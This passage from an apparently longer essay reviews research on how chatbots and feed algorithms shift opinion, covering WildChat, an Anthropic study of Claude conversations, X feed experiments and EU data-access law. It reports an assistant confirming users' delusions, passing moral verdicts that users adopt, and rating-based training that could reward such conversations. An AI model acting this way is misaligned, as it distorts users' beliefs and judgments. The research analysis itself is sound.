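The second prediction was that the trend turns downward when a new version of a model replaces the old one. The analysis fitted separate curves before and after each switch and tested for a change of slope on that date, since most other influences change gradually. On the main measure, the trend turned down significantly at all three switches for which data were available. For the last GPT-3.5 version, however, only two of the six measures showed a significant downturn, and one, the entropy of topics, turned upward (*p* = 0.06).

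Qiu and colleagues also followed individual users from the most active 1%, including 181 in the main analysis. After controlling for time, language and other factors, each update was associated with lower diversity on all six measures. Two of these effects were statistically significant, but the effect on the main measure was not (*p* = 0.07).

The downturns could have other causes. A new version may be better or worse at certain tasks, or refuse different requests, which would change what people ask without changing what they believe. Users could also choose between models, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that some specialised work moved from one to the other. GPT-4 data were missing for about four months in the middle of the period. The feedback explanation also requires newer versions to have learned from newer human data. OpenAI gave the same training cutoff, September 2021, for all the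 GPT-3.5 versions in the study, so newer opinions could have entered those models only through later fine-tuning.

A more direct test would check whether users move towards the views a new version expresses. The WildChat analysis doesn't measure those views, so it can't provide *D* or *r*.

There appears to be no direct replication. The closest independent check is *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which counts how many kinds of task each person uses a chatbot for. Users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot narrowed their range by about 10% to 30% between the first and last quarters of their history. In WildChat, users with low or moderate activity widened their range, and the heaviest users showed no significant change. Qiu and colleagues similarly found that diversity tended to fall with use among heavy users and rise among light ones. New users may be discovering what the system can do, and people who find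 it unhelpful leave early.

Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and that seems right. They suggest that AI companies run randomised trials, or that outsiders, with users' consent, alter chatbot replies through a browser extension.

### Disempowerment patterns in Claude conversations

Chat logs can also show how people use AI advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. (Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.) They studied *situational disempowerment*, in which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This differs from losing influence over the economy, the state or culture, but they argue that it could contribute to that loss if teams of people and AI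 systems outcompete people working alone.

A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured *potential*, meaning conversations in which such a distortion could occur. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the potential in the rest from none to severe. Severe cases included the assistant confirming a user's delusions about a plot and users handing over moral judgments or many personal decisions. The researchers counted a distortion as *actualized* only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting having sent an AI-drafted message ("it wasn't me").

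| Pattern | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments, or actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% each |
| Actualized distortion of beliefs | 0.048% |
| Actualized distortion of actions | 0.018% |
| Actualized distortion of value judgments | None found |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | About 0.3% |

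Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% on society and culture, but in less than 1% on software. The study's closest evidence on public opinion is a group of conversations in which the assistant passed definitive moral judgments on public figures and institutions, and users accepted them without giving reasons of their own.

The ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, since "mild" counts as agreeing with "moderate". The actualized rates are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice was bad.

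A rate per conversation is not a share of the population, and the difference can be huge. Suppose everybody has 200 conversations a year. If the severe cases of reality distortion are spread at random, the chance that a given person has at least one is

$$1-(1-0.00076)^{200} \approx 14\%$$

If instead the same few people are affected in every conversation, the share is 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues didn't follow users across conversations, so their data fit either figure. Their illustration, that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations, doesn't show how many different people are affected either.

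The rate also doesn't show which way opinions move. If a chatbot convinces one user that a government plot exists and another that a real scandal is a hoax, both cases raise the rate, though average opinion may not move. Conversely, a system could shift millions of people slightly towards its own position without a single severe case, so the rate can't substitute for *D* or *r*.

Trends are harder still to interpret. Ordinary conversations are deleted after a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential increased, especially from around June 2025, even within the riskiest subjects. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. Also, as models improve, fewer users complain about simple failures, which raises the share of all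 other conversations in the sample. Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average, so a company that trained its models on these ratings alone might encourage such conversations.

### Experiments that change the feed

Responsiveness is easier to estimate when researchers can randomly change what people see. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did this in the summer of 2023 without the platform's cooperation. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

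People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right on a combined index of political attitudes. Of this group, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. One of the researchers told PsyPost that these effects are small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks.

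A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed, so we can try to estimate *r*. Among political posts, the conservative share was 2.5 percentage points higher on the algorithmic feed. Dividing the 5.5-point difference in views on the Trump investigations by 2.5 gives 2.2, as if people had moved twice as far as the source, but *r* can't exceed 1 in the copying model. The estimate fails because a share of posts and a share of people aren't on the same scale, even though both are percentages.

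Standard deviations avoid this mismatch but not the others. For participants who installed the extension, switching the algorithm on raised the conservative share of their feed by 0.35 standard deviations, so the ratio is 0.12/0.35 = 0.34. The 95% interval for the change in content alone runs from 0.06 to 0.64, so the ratio could be several times smaller or larger. The algorithm also showed fewer news outlets and more activists and entertainers, so dividing by the change in conservative share attributes the effect of all these changes to one of them. It is safer to report the effect of switching the algorithm on without converting it to *r*.

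Switching the algorithm *off* had no detectable effect on attitudes, probably because the algorithm had already led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. People who chose the chronological feed before the study may also differ in ways that the researchers couldn't observe. In either case, a coupled model with a single *r* would wrongly predict that removing a source's influence undoes its effect. Network methods could also mislead here, because the algorithm changed whom people followed but not which party they supported.

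Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization in either direction. So opinion can move towards a source's content while dislike between the parties stays the same. A modeller who tracked only polarization would have missed the change in opinion.

Other experiments have changed polarization itself. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes one on X in which ranking hostile partisan posts higher increased affective polarization and ranking them lower decreased it. The largest test, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 9,386 Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Its five algorithms promoted content such as compassionate posts, posts that both parties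 would value, or reliable news.

On average the algorithms reduced the index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, about as much as it grows in two and a half years on its long-term trend. Support for partisan violence didn't change. All five estimates were in the direction of less polarization, but only two were significant on their own.

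These effects are small, and the experiment couldn't include phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, because writers and politicians would adapt to the new algorithm. That is plausible but untested. Starnini and colleagues describe earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which showing people fewer like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts did not reduce polarized attitudes.

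The five algorithms also didn't promote a position, so the results are evidence about how a feed can affect hostility, not about *r*.

### How estimates from platforms fail

A few heavy users can dominate any count of posts. If the people at both extremes in Spread write ten posts each and everybody else writes one, counting posts instead of people lowers entropy from 1.00 to 0.70 and raises ER from 0.32 to 0.77, while *D* stays at 0.50. If only those who share the source's position write ten posts, *D* drops to 0.18. Researchers can check for this effect by counting each person once and seeing whether the result changes.

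Users also differ from the public. In Stray and colleagues' sample, 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. WildChat's users came to a site for AI developers and agreed to share their chats, as *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) explains, although Qiu and colleagues describe the dataset as free of self-selection bias. Weighting by age, education and party helps, but platforms often don't provide this information. Changes in who uses a platform are harder to notice. If 20 of the 50 opponents in Two camps leave, *D* among the remaining users falls from 0.50 to 0.375 even though nobody has changed their mind. Following the same accounts over time would show this.

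AI-written posts dilute the data much as artificial respondents dilute surveys, but one operator can run many accounts and choose where on the scale to put them. Ten fake accounts at 0 in "With the source" would raise ER from 0.09 to 0.34. Typical signs of such accounts are near-identical wording, bursts of activity and posting without pause, though capable systems can avoid all three. It is less worrying when a person asks an AI system to polish a post, because the opinion is still theirs. The wording becomes more uniform, however, so text diversity falls while the entropy of positions stays the same. Comparing these two measures would reveal the effect.

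A language model used as a classifier may also be biased towards its own views. Suppose it correctly classifies 90% of posts that share its view but only 80% of those that oppose it. If the public is evenly divided, its overall accuracy is 85%, but it estimates support for its own side at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%. Researchers can detect this bias with human labels only if they check the error rates separately for each side.

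The problem is worse if the classifier and the source are the same system. An update could change the source's position and the classifier's reading of posts at once, so the public would seem to follow the source even if people kept writing the same things. A researcher should keep the classifier fixed and run old and new versions on the same set of old posts. Sharma and colleagues had Claude rate conversations with Claude, which is defensible because they compared its ratings with human ones, but a check with another company's model would have made the rates more convincing.

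### What data researchers can obtain

Anyone can study WildChat, which has full transcripts with approximate locations and disguised IP addresses, but it ends in May 2024. Many people now use far more capable models and ask them different things. Current conversations belong to the AI companies. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales so that others could repeat the analysis, but only a company with its own logs can repeat it at the same scale.

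Outside researchers can instead ask users for their data. Gauthier and colleagues collected the list of followed accounts for 2,387 participants, and in their second survey 599 people, about one in eight, ran the extension. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items that participants saw. Both groups could link these data to survey answers, which makes such panels more useful than a much larger collection of anonymous posts. However, the panels cost money, include only people who are willing to install monitoring software, and provide little or no data from phones.

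Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two further routes to data. Both cover services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines. The first requires these companies to let qualified researchers use public data, such as posts and their reach. The second, which opened in October 2025, lets researchers apply through a national regulator for non-public data. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to elections and public debate.

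The second route could be especially valuable for estimating *r*. The Commission's rules list records of what individual users saw and the results of platforms' own experiments among the data that researchers may request. If a platform has already tested two versions of its algorithm on random groups, the hardest part is done, and a researcher would only need to add a measure of opinion. But researchers with a legal right to data may still wait a long time for them. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

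The law is less helpful for chatbots because it was written with social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind. A chatbot company has these duties only if the Commission designates its service, and private conversations raise stronger privacy objections than public posts. Researchers could still ask for aggregate data that identify nobody, such as how the system's answers to a fixed list of political questions changed with each update and how many people used each version. With those two series and a panel survey, they could try to estimate *r* without reading anyone's conversations.
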